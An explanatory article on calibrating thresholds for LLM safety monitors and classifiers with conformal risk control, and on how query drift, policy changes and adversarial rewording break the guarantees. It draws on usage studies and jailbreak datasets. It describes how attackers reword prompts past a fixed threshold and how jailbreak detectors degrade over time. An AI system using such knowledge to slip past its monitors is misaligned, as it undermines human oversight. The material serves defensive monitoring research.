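# Fixed calibration in risk control for language model safety, and how it fails when user queries change

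## How a safety threshold is calibrated and what the guarantee assumes

Large language models (LLMs) sometimes produce harmful or false text even after being trained not to. Developers therefore often add a safety classifier, a second model that reads a request or an answer and returns a score for how safe it is. Someone then has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system blocks the answer, declines to respond or passes the case to a human reviewer.

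Developers can guess a safety threshold or calibrate it. To calibrate it, they collect queries and outputs, have people or a stronger model label each one safe or unsafe, and look for a threshold that performs acceptably on those cases. Statisticians have developed versions of this procedure, called risk control, that provably bound how often the system will fail on cases that nobody has labelled yet. The proof assumes that these later cases resemble the labelled ones. If users of the deployed model send new kinds of request, the bound may no longer hold, even though the threshold and the classifier have not changed.

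### A monitor with one threshold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest possible monitors. The language model writes its output in steps, which may be tokens (words or parts of words), lines of reasoning or whole turns of a conversation. After each step, a separate classifier returns a score, such as the probability that the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold, λ. The alarm can stop the generation, trigger a stronger classifier or alert a human. The same λ applies to every step and every user.

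The monitor's false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs it flags, and its missed detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs it lets pass. Raising λ produces more alarms, which lowers the missed detection rate and raises the false alarm rate. The operator chooses which rate to limit, and the other then depends on the quality of the classifier.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on wrong answers to mathematics problems and on harmful text. Some of the harmful text came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which contains conversations where testers spent several turns trying to make a language model misbehave, each rated for how well the attack worked. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, scored the conversation after every turn. Schirmer and colleagues compared the monitor with a method from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), designed for LLM agents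 that work through a task in many actions. At each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the whole history of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when that ratio passes a limit. It is a sequential hypothesis test, which means its error rate stays under control however often one checks the accumulating evidence. *E-valuator* reported that the method outperformed plain thresholds on the raw score across six datasets and three agents.

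The two methods performed more similarly in the new experiments. On both harm datasets, every monitor kept its false alarm rate within the level set for it. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives detection rates for both methods. With a false alarm rate of 20% allowed, both caught about 80% of Mistral-7B's incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both also caught nearly all the harmful exchanges in FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless exchanges for which the classifier had been specially trained. In the red-teaming dataset, the simple threshold caught 32% of harmful conversations and e-valuator caught 54%, but the threshold raised its alarms earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator.

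The paper's description "competitive" is fair for mathematics and FineHarm but overstates the red teaming results. The speed advantage also needs careful interpretation, because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the unsafe conversations that a monitor flagged, so a monitor that misses slow-building attacks will look faster for that reason alone. The results show more firmly that detection depends heavily on the score, and no choice of λ can make up for a weak one. When the researchers replaced the dedicated mathematics verifier with the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, detection near a 30% false alarm rate fell from above 90% to around 50%.

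The guarantee covers only the type of error the threshold was calibrated for. In the red-teaming results, the false alarm rate stayed within its limit, but about two thirds of the harmful conversations raised no alarm. An operator who wants to limit missed detections has to calibrate for that rate instead, which the single threshold allows. Schirmer and colleagues claim this as an advantage over sequential tests, which they say can control only false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues disagree in a footnote, arguing that the same technique limits missed detections if the two hypotheses are swapped. They appear to be right about the mathematics, but a swapped test gathers evidence that a run is fine and flags any run it has not cleared by the end, so it can no longer raise an alarm early.

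### The calibration rule

To control the missed detection rate, for example, the operator gathers n unsafe outputs and runs the classifier on each. For a given λ, the *loss* of one case is 0 if the monitor raises an alarm and 1 if it does not. The *risk* is the expected loss on future cases, which here is the missed detection rate in deployment. The *risk budget*, α, is the highest risk the operator will accept.

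An obvious procedure is to pick the λ with the fewest alarms whose average loss on the calibration set is no more than α. That is slightly too optimistic, because the operator has fitted λ to those very cases. Conformal risk control corrects for the optimism by requiring

n/(n+1) × (average loss at λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The left-hand side is the corrected empirical risk, which is the average loss after adding the next case to arrive and assuming its loss is the largest possible. The operator chooses the λ that raises the fewest alarms among those that meet the condition. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α, for any n and any classifier. If the loss can exceed 1, its maximum B replaces the 1 in the second term.

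The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the n calibration cases and the next case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption. Suppose an onlooker knows the losses of all n+1 cases and picks the threshold with the fewest alarms at which their average loss is at most α. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at the onlooker's threshold is that average, which is at most α. The operator cannot find this threshold without the next case's label, and so assumes the worst possible loss for that case. Any λ that meets the operator's condition therefore also meets the onlooker's, so the operator's threshold is at least as cautious. More caution never adds misses, so the expected loss at the operator's threshold is also at most α.

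This argument doesn't require a good classifier, but a poor one raises more alarms. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a layer of this kind to mark likely errors in medical summaries. They found that the choice of scoring model determined how many sentences a clinician had to review to meet a given budget, but the budget held whichever model they used. The correction also wastes little of the budget. For independent cases and a loss without sudden jumps, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), so with 1,000 cases the rule leaves at most about 0.2 percentage points of the budget unused.

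The second term sets a floor on the corrected risk. Even if the calibration set contains no misses, the corrected risk is still 1/(n+1), so no threshold can meet a smaller budget. A budget of 1% therefore needs at least 99 unsafe cases, and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999. When no threshold passes, the rule falls back on the most cautious setting, which here means flagging everything. This stays within any budget but is useless, because it doesn't separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

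For a bound on missed detections, the n in the formula counts only unsafe outputs, because only unsafe outputs can be missed. If 2% of a sample of 1,000 labelled outputs are unsafe, n is 20 and the floor is 1/21, or 4.8%. The other 980 labels are useful only for the false alarm rate.

### On average, or with high probability

Conformal risk control bounds the average risk over possible calibration sets as well as over the next case. An operator has only one calibration set. If it happens to contain unusually easy cases, the threshold is too lax and the true risk stays above α for as long as the threshold is in use. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on when a reasoning model should decline to answer, states explicitly that the bound does not hold for every calibration split, so a test result above α does not contradict it.

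An example from Angelopoulos and colleagues gives an idea of the spread. They calibrated a system that outlines growths in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels, and repeated the exercise over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each time. The mean risk was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 percentage points. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, more than two in five splits came out above 10%. (Some of that scatter comes from the limited number of test images and not from the threshold.)

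In high-probability control, the operator also chooses a failure probability δ, say 5%, and computes an upper confidence bound for each λ, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. Among the values of λ whose bound is at most α, the operator sets the threshold to the one that raises the fewest alarms. The true risk is then at most α for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets.

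High-probability control needs a larger margin between the observed miss rate and the limit than conformal risk control does. With 1,000 unsafe calibration cases and a 3% limit on the miss rate, conformal risk control accepts a threshold that misses 29 of them. The exact binomial 95% upper bound for 29 misses in 1,000 is about 3.9%, so high-probability control rejects that threshold and accepts one with only about 20 misses. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, compared with 1/n for conformal risk control, so it usually needs many more labels. Because of the larger margin, the high-probability threshold caught fewer wrong answers than the one from conformal risk control in the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, at the same nominal false alarm level. They recommend high-probability control where a single violation would have serious consequences and labels are plentiful.

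Bedi and colleagues use both methods in one product. Conformal risk control limits the probability that a summary contains an unflagged invented sentence, and a high-probability method limits the average share of important omissions that the system fails to flag for review. With both limits set at 15%, the measured risks across five datasets ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% for inventions and from 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. The researchers attribute the wide margin below the limit for omissions to the high-probability method's stricter guarantee.

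Two qualifications apply to those results, as to most experiments of this type. First, the researchers split their documents at random into calibration and test sets, which, as they point out, makes the two exchangeable by construction. A good result on such a test confirms the mathematics and the code, but not that next month's documents will resemble this month's. Second, the guarantee depends on the labels, most of which came from GPT-5. On whether a sentence was an important omission, GPT-5's agreement with clinicians was 0.80 on one dataset and 0.66 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two clinicians agreed with each other only somewhat more, at 0.85 and 0.72. Even so, a 15% budget measured by GPT-5's labels is not the same as a 15% budget for harm.

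### How the guarantee can fail without any shift

The last step of the proof requires that more caution never increases the loss, a condition called monotonicity. False alarms and missed detections meet this condition when there is one threshold, because moving λ in one direction can only add alarms. Other quantities that operators care about do not meet it. Suppose a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and the operator wants to limit the error rate *among the answers given*. Loosening the threshold lowers that rate if it lets in one more correct answer and raises it if it lets in a wrong one, so the rate can rise and fall several times as the threshold moves.

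Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, built an exact counterexample for this case. It applies to an earlier published rule, Linear Expectation Constraints, which selects the loosest threshold at which the calibration errors still fit the budget. In the example, uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answers with scores below 0.1 are always right, those from 0.1 to 0.2 always wrong, those from 0.2 to 0.6 always right, and the rest always wrong. The cases are drawn independently from this one distribution, so exchangeability holds. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, the researchers enumerated all 3,276 ways the cases can divide among the four bands and found an error rate of 20.8% among accepted answers.

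The 20.8% is an exact calculation with no sampling noise, so it disproves the claim that exchangeable data are enough for such a rule. The excess is only 0.8 points on an invented distribution, however, and the paper does not claim that the rule fails everywhere. Across 60 configurations on real question-answering benchmarks, the observed error rate was above target in 21, and clearly so in only four. In principle, the excess can be much larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that applying conformal risk control to an arbitrary non-monotone loss can bring the expected loss as close as one likes to its maximum, whatever the budget.

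When the loss is not monotone in the threshold, one can replace each case's loss at a given threshold with its worst value at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores monotonicity but tends to make the chosen threshold more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the proof into two parts: monotonicity makes the procedure stable, meaning that leaving one case out does not raise the average loss, and stability gives the bound. A non-monotone procedure that is stable to within β can then keep its guarantee at α if the target is set to α − β. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) instead derives a finite-sample allowance that covers every threshold on a grid at once. This allowance is typically larger than the stability correction.

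A more ordinary mistake is to add a filter behind a calibrated threshold, for instance to reduce nuisance alarms. This also voids the guarantee, which covered only the system without the filter. Bedi and colleagues flag a possible omission for the clinician only if it passes two tests, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. They show that calibrating one test and then adding the other uncalibrated can break the bound, because the second test removes true omissions that the first had caught.

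### What an average conceals

The guarantee holds if the loss is monotone, the cases are exchangeable and there is no extra filter. It is marginal, meaning it bounds the average loss over all cases but may not hold for a particular kind of case.

For example, a monitor might be calibrated for missed detections on 1,000 unsafe cases. It misses 2% of the 950 cases that come from common kinds of request and 20% of the 50 that come from a rare kind, for a total of 19 + 10 = 29 misses. The corrected risk is (29 + 1)/1,001, or 2.997%, which is just under a budget of 3%, so the threshold passes.

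If unsafe cases occur in the same proportions in deployment as in calibration, the overall risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, which is within the 3% budget. For the rare kind, however, the risk is 20% from the first day, nearly seven times the budget. Calibrating separately on the rare kind would reveal this, but 50 cases is a small sample. Missing just one of them gives a corrected risk of 2/51, or 3.9%, so a threshold would have to catch all 50 to meet a separate 3% budget.

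If the rare kind grows to 30% of unsafe cases, the risk becomes 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%, even though the threshold, the classifier and the risk for each kind of case are unchanged. Each percentage point that shifts from common to rare adds 0.18 percentage points of risk, so the risk reaches the 3% limit when the rare share is about 5.6%, barely above where it started.

General bounds on the damage are loose. When a threshold is calibrated on one distribution and used on another, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds the expected risk by α plus the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. That distance is 0.25 between a 95/5 mix and a 70/30 mix with the same cases within each kind, so the bound is 28%, while the true risk is 7.4%. The bound is this loose because it assumes nothing about which cases have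 become more frequent, and so must allow for the monitor missing all of them.

### Kinds of change

The example is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of queries changes but the risk of any given query does not. This can change both error rates, because each is an average over the safe or the unsafe cases, and a new mix alters the weights. If the mix changes only among safe cases or only among unsafe ones, the error rate for the other group stays the same. For example, if users begin to send many more harmless questions about chemistry, and the classifier tends to flag chemistry, the false alarm rate rises but the missed detection rate does not change. Covariate shift is also the easiest kind of shift to handle, because an operator who knows how much the frequency of each query has changed can weight the calibration cases to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of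 their guarantee for that case, and name the need to know the form of the shift as one of the method's two main limitations.

A change in the *share of unsafe cases* alone does not affect either error rate. Suppose unsafe outputs rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, but the mix of outputs within each class stays the same. Both error rates stay the same because each is computed within a single class. The proof also still applies, since a threshold calibrated on unsafe cases requires only that later unsafe cases be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

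Even when a monitor's error rates stay at their calibrated values, a rise in the share of unsafe outputs increases the operator's workload and exposure. For example, suppose a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 2.9% missed detection rate checks 10,000 outputs. If 1% are unsafe, about three unsafe outputs get through, and about one in six of the roughly 590 alarms is genuine. If 5% are unsafe, between 14 and 15 get through, and about half of the roughly 960 alarms are genuine. Unsafe outputs let through have then grown fivefold as a share of all traffic. Whether this counts as a breach depends on whether the operator's budget limits that share or the monitor's error rates.

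Under *concept shift*, the risk or correct label of a query changes even though the query itself does not. For example, a company may decide that advice on medication doses now counts as unsafe. Advice that the classifier correctly left unflagged then becomes a missed detection, and advice that it flagged is no longer a false alarm. The missed-detection and false-alarm rates can move in either direction while the scores stay the same. Updating the language model or adding a new instruction around the user's question can also change the risk by changing the outputs. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the risk under an old threshold reached 0.203, against a limit of 0.10, after a switch to a prompt template that elicits reasoning. Reweighting by query frequency does not help, because the frequencies have not changed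 and the old labels or scores no longer apply.

*Adversarial change* comes from people who respond to the monitor itself. An attacker whose request sets off an alarm can reword it until a version scores above λ. The cases that arrive then depend on the threshold, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. The bound on the missed detection rate fails, but the bound on the false alarm rate usually still holds, because people with harmless requests have no reason to alter them. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a limited defence, which is to define in advance a set of alterations an attacker might make, give each calibration case the worst loss over that set, and calibrate as usual. The bound then covers only attacks inside the set, and for free text it is hard to specify a set that includes everything an inventive attacker might try.

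The red-teaming results do not show how well the single-threshold monitor would work against such people. The testers were adversarial, but they were attacking the language model. Anthropic had published the transcripts by 2022, years before anyone calibrated this threshold, so no tester was trying to get past it.

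## How user queries and risks change after deployment

The shifts in the previous section were hypothetical. Three companies that run chatbots have published measurements of real use, and academics have compiled public chat logs and collections of attacks with dates. In these data, the mix of queries changes considerably within a year. There is much less evidence on whether the risk changes with it, because most of the logs have no safety labels.

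### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans and used a language model to classify one message from each. The March edition of the *Economic Index* (Anthropic, 2026) compared two samples of Claude conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

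| Source | Service and period | Conversations | Change in share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | about 1.1 million | unrelated to work, 53% to 73%; writing, 36% to 24%; seeking information, 14% to 24%; technical help, 12% to 5% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | 1 million in the February sample | personal use, 35% to 42%; coursework, 19% to 12%; ten most common tasks, 24% to 19% |
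| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot, April to September 2024 | about 175,000 | simple factual lookups, 62% to 49%; more complex research, 13% to 19%; text generation, 6% to 12% |

The ChatGPT figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a change affects the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Over the year, writing and technical help lost about 19 percentage points of traffic to other topics. If a monitor's false alarm rate within each topic stays the same and nearly all messages are harmless, this shift can change the overall false alarm rate by at most 0.19 times the difference between the highest and lowest topic rates. For a monitor whose rates range from 1% to 10% across topics, that is at most 1.7 percentage points. A change of that size could push the overall rate above the permitted level if it was already close, but it would not make the monitor useless.

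Estimating missed detections in the same way would require knowing the mix of topics among unsafe messages. Chatterji and colleagues ran five classifiers, which covered work, topic, intent, job task and the quality of the exchange, but not safety. They also excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who had opted out of model training, and banned accounts. The banned accounts probably produced some of the traffic that a safety monitor most needs to catch.

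In the Claude data, almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so people were mostly doing familiar things in new proportions. Reweighting old calibration cases can address this kind of change. However, the categories are coarse, because Anthropic sorts conversations by a US government list of job tasks, and one entry can cover both harmless and harmful versions of the same work. Some of the change was also temporary, since Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays. It attributes part of the wider change in use to new, more casual users.

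The studies differ on whether new or existing users drive the change. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users and found that individuals barely changed their habits. Most of the drift came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that the rise in non-work use of ChatGPT came mainly from changes within groups of users who had signed up at about the same time. These findings could both be true because the ChatGPT figures count messages rather than people. A group's share of non-work messages can rise when its casual users become more active, even if nobody changes what they ask for.

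The population of users also changed quickly. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users after one year to more than 700 million by July 2025, and it grew faster in lower-income countries. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first months to 48% in June 2025. A calibration set from the first year would therefore have come from a much smaller and different group of people than those using ChatGPT in mid-2025.

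### Weekly swings and longer sessions

Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found large swings within a week. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice as large as the change between November and February. Emotional support, medical questions and investment advice became more common, while business correspondence declined. Tax questions were eight times as common around the US filing deadline in April as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply the day after the deadline.

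A threshold calibrated on a few weekdays is applied to a different mix of queries every Saturday. Calibrating on whole weeks keeps the average risk over the week within the budget, but the weekend risk can still exceed it if the weekday risk is low enough to offset the excess.

Conversations can also become longer. On Copilot, the average number of user messages per conversation grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level in six months. If a monitor applies one threshold after every turn, each additional turn is another chance for a false alarm. For example, if every harmless turn had an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless four-turn conversation would trigger a false alarm 3.9% of the time and a six-turn conversation 5.9% of the time. The false alarm rate per conversation would rise by about half, even though the rate per turn stayed the same.

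Tool use changes sessions more deeply. According to Anthropic, most Claude use a year earlier was conversational, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that the model does largely by itself. In the June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post in Claude's chat and Cowork products had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt. These figures compare products and don't show a trend, but they do show that agent sessions differ greatly from the chat turns on which a threshold may have been calibrated. New automated uses can also spread quickly. Among developers who connect Claude to their own software, the shares of traffic for sales outreach and for automated trading both at least doubled in the three months to February.

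### What public logs add

Companies rarely release their users' conversations, so outside researchers rely heavily on a few public logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat* by offering users free access to OpenAI's models in return for consent to publish the transcripts. Their release contains 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 through April 2024.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures drift in WildChat. It sorts English opening prompts by date, splits them into 12 consecutive blocks and compares samples of 1,000 prompts from earlier and later periods. Its main measure, MAUVE, scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Random splits scored 0.96 on average, while earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, and the score fell as the gap in time grew. Prompts from different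 regions scored only 0.05. Language may explain part of the regional result, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

Seegmiller and Preum then trained small models on older prompts and compared their answers with those of models also trained on data from the later period. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The paper reports an average loss rate of 73% for models without matching data, but the models trained only on older prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When the training and test prompts came from different groups of users, the models without matching data lost 87% and won 2%, even though those prompts overlapped more than earlier and later ones did, with a score of 0.61. The amount of drift in the text therefore predicted the loss in performance poorly. GPT-4o compared general answer quality, so the experiment does not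 show how drift affects a safety classifier.

WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the mix of tasks among WildChat's users most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. They excluded all data from September 2024 onwards because so many of the later requests were templated and automated. Conversation length fell slightly in WildChat, which also differed from Copilot's trend.

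In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, 78% of turns are in English and user prompts average 70 tokens, compared with 53% and 296 tokens in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, revealed a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These are differences between services, and neither log can represent the traffic of a third service.

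The newer and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that its public version contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. The public version can help estimate false alarms, but it lacks most of the cases needed to study missed detections.

### Flagged content and attacks

The first WildChat release included toxic conversations, and Zhao and colleagues tracked their frequency by month. In April and May 2023, automated tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's turns than of the users'. The chatbot's share dropped sharply from June and kept falling afterwards. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. The update thus seems to have changed the risk of a harmful answer, which could happen even if users behaved the same way. The later trend is harder to interpret because the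 mix of models also changed. The researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October for lack of money, and by January 2024 that service carried more conversations than the GPT-3.5 one.

Many users who tried to get around the model's safety training copied *jailbreaks*, prompts designed for that purpose, from the internet. The seven most prominent in WildChat appeared nearly 10,000 times. Their success rates, measured by whether a tool flagged the answer, ranged from 16% to 71%, and the jailbreak that the most people tried had the lowest rate. The risk can therefore change when users switch to a different jailbreak, even if the number of attempts stays the same.

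*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how such turnover affects a safety classifier. Using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, the researchers trained a detector on the first month and then left it unchanged. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, which is more than five times what an operator with a 1% limit on missed jailbreaks would allow. A detector retrained every week with correct labels missed only 0.3% over the whole period, which suggests that the later jailbreaks were no harder to recognise for a detector that had seen recent examples.

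The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the unchanged detector missed only 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. Its average detection rate had a margin of error of about two percentage points across ten training runs, and the figures for the last month came from a single run.

Most of the attacks were also simulated. The researchers built 3,000 of them by drawing ten templates a day from 76 on a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked, then adding harmful requests from other collections. On average, half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. Changes in the data over time therefore reflect votes on a website more than attacks on a working service. The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it.

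Gradual turnover may also be easier to handle than the appearance of new types of attack. Piet and colleagues tested their regularly retrained detector on two types of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

Real jailbreaks were rare in the WildChat sample that supplied the harmless prompts. The researchers found 54 among about 19,700 prompts, or roughly 0.3%, but they checked by hand only the prompts that drew a flagged answer from a test model. At that rate, an operator would have to screen about 36,000 prompts to find the 99 unsafe cases that a 1% budget requires.

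### When the model or the policy changes

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) describes a test in which an agent built on successive versions of OpenAI's models answered the same multi-step research questions. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 80% of the final answers differed between the March and June versions. Some of the problems arose because the models did not always follow the reply format the agent required. The changed answers were not necessarily less safe, but for a monitor that scores outputs, calibration cases from March would have been a poor sample of what the same questions produced in June.

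The effect of a change in the developer's safety policy is harder to estimate from these data, because Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, and the usage studies sort conversations by topic and task. WildChat gives indirect evidence, because Zhao and colleagues labelled it with two tools that define toxicity differently. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns and the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but both flagged only 3.73%.

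If an operator used OpenAI's tool to define unsafe turns and later switched to Detoxify, the share of unsafe turns would rise by about a third even if the queries stayed the same. About 38% of the turns originally counted as unsafe would become safe, and 54% of the turns counted as unsafe after the switch would previously have been safe. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one tool had flagged and found most of the flags justified, so these differences are not all errors. A real policy revision would probably change fewer labels than a switch between two unrelated tools. The operator can measure a revision's effect on old traffic by relabelling the stored calibration cases under the new policy.

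## Predicting how soon a prompt yields an unsafe answer

The monitors described so far score text that a model has already written. A developer may also want to know in advance how risky a prompt is. Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one the next time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *time-to-unsafe-sampling* as the number of answers the model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. Davidov and colleagues presented the final version at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, in May 2026.

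The method gives each prompt a lower bound on the number of answers it takes to get an unsafe one. A bound of 100 means the first 99 answers are predicted to be safe. A small predictor model calculates the bound from the prompt alone, so the developer can get a bound for a new prompt without generating or checking any answers. The developer could then run more intensive safety checks on prompts with low bounds.

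In this section, a *miss* is a prompt whose first unsafe answer comes earlier than its predicted bound. The developer sets a risk budget α for the share of misses, such as 10%, and the paper calls the remaining 90% the coverage.

### Why rare failures go unseen

Suppose each answer to a prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe. It takes 1,000 answers on average to get the first unsafe one. If the developer can generate only 100 answers per prompt, about 90% of such prompts will produce no unsafe answer. Leaving those prompts out of the data gives an average of about 50 answers, because only the early failures remain. Counting them as failures at the hundredth answer gives about 95. Both figures are far too low, and the underestimate grows as models get safer. Davidov and colleagues mention prompts that might need around 100 million answers before an unsafe one becomes likely.

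Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that these patients survived at least that long, and they call such observations *censored*. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that uses them. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to dialogues with a model, treating those still safe after ten turns as censored. Earlier, *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) used conformal methods to calculate lower bounds on patients' survival times.

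Survival methods usually assume that, among similar patients, when observation stops is unrelated to when the patient dies. This may not hold in medicine, for instance if sicker patients drop out. With a language model, the developer chooses how many answers to generate for each prompt, and can make the assumption hold by basing that choice only on the prompts and a random draw.

### How the method sets the bounds

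The predictor is a language model trained to estimate p, the probability that an answer to a given prompt is unsafe. If answers are independent, the number of answers that keeps the chance of a miss at or below a level τ is

log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For τ = 10%, this gives a bound of 106 when p is 0.001 and a bound of 6 when p is 0.02. If the estimates of p were perfect, the developer could set τ to α. Because they are not, the developer calibrates τ on prompts that the predictor has not seen. A higher τ raises the bound for every prompt and produces more misses, so τ has the same role as the threshold λ in the monitors.

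To find the miss rate for a given τ, the developer could generate answers to every calibration prompt until one is unsafe or the prompt reaches its bound. That is expensive for prompts with high bounds, so the method tests only a random selection of them. If a prompt has probability π of being selected, it counts 1/π times when it is. A prompt with a one-in-four chance therefore counts four times, which on average gives it the same influence as if the developer had always tested it. The factor 1/π is the *inverse-censoring weight*, and the estimated miss rate is

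(1/n) × (sum of the weights of tested prompts that fail before their bound),

where n is the number of calibration prompts, tested or not.

For example, suppose 8,000 calibration prompts have a bound of 50 and 2,000 have a bound of 800. The developer tests all of the first group and a random quarter of the second (about 500 prompts). If 600 prompts in the first group and 75 of those tested in the second fail early, the estimated miss rate is (600 × 1 + 75 × 4)/10,000 = 9%. Without weights, it would be 675/8,500, or 7.9%, which is too low because the second group fails more often and is underrepresented. The test needs at most about 800,000 answers, compared with 2 million for testing every prompt.

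Large weights make the estimate unstable because a few heavily weighted prompts can dominate it. In the simplest version of the method, which the paper calls Naive, each prompt gets a random cap on its number of answers, regardless of its bound. If the average cap is 100, a prompt with a bound of 500 gets a high enough cap less than 1% of the time, and when it does, it gets a weight of about 150.

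The main version, called Optimized, chooses the selection probabilities that minimise the average weight within the total budget for answers. A prompt's selection probability, π, is then proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers budgeted for it, up to a maximum of 1. The example above follows this rule, since the second group is budgeted 16 times as many answers per prompt and has a quarter of the chance of selection. The method also caps every bound at M, so no weight exceeds the larger of 1 and M divided by the average number of answers per calibration prompt.

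The developer can use the same answers to estimate the miss rate for many values of τ, because a run long enough to test a bound of 800 also shows whether the prompt failed before 400. The method selects the largest τ for which the estimated miss rate is at most α at that value and all lower ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem is a form of high-probability control. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for training and calibration, the miss rate on new prompts is at most

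α + √( (2γ² + 5)/n × log(1/δ) ),

where γ is the largest possible weight. The guarantee holds for any language model, any method of labelling answers and any predictor, however inaccurate.

The square root is the slack, the amount by which the true miss rate may exceed the budget. With a maximum weight of 10, 10,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, the slack is √(205/10,000 × 2.996), or about 0.25. A developer who sets a 10% budget is therefore guaranteed only a miss rate below about 35%. Reducing the slack to 0.05 with the same maximum weight would take about 246,000 calibration prompts.

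The formal version of the theorem in the paper's appendix has the same slack. It also includes conditions that the short version omits or abbreviates, including that the developer knows the selection probabilities exactly and that outcomes are independent given the prompts. The constants are looser than necessary. Under the same conditions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a slack of √((γ² + 1)/(2n) × log(1/δ)), or about 0.12. This is half the published figure but still more than the 10% budget.

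In practice, the method does much better than the theorem guarantees. Davidov and colleagues tested it on 100,000 artificial prompts. Of these, 90% had unsafe probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the rest between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. With a maximum weight of 10 and 45,000 calibration prompts, the published slack is about 12 percentage points. The Optimized method nevertheless stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget, and again when they repeated the experiment with 20 different random splits.

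### The experiment with Llama 3.2

For a test on real text, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxicity. They gave a language model the first half of each sentence to complete. The experiment needed about 30 million completions, so they chose a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They labelled each completion as toxic or not with Detoxify, the open-source classifier that Zhao and colleagues also ran on WildChat.

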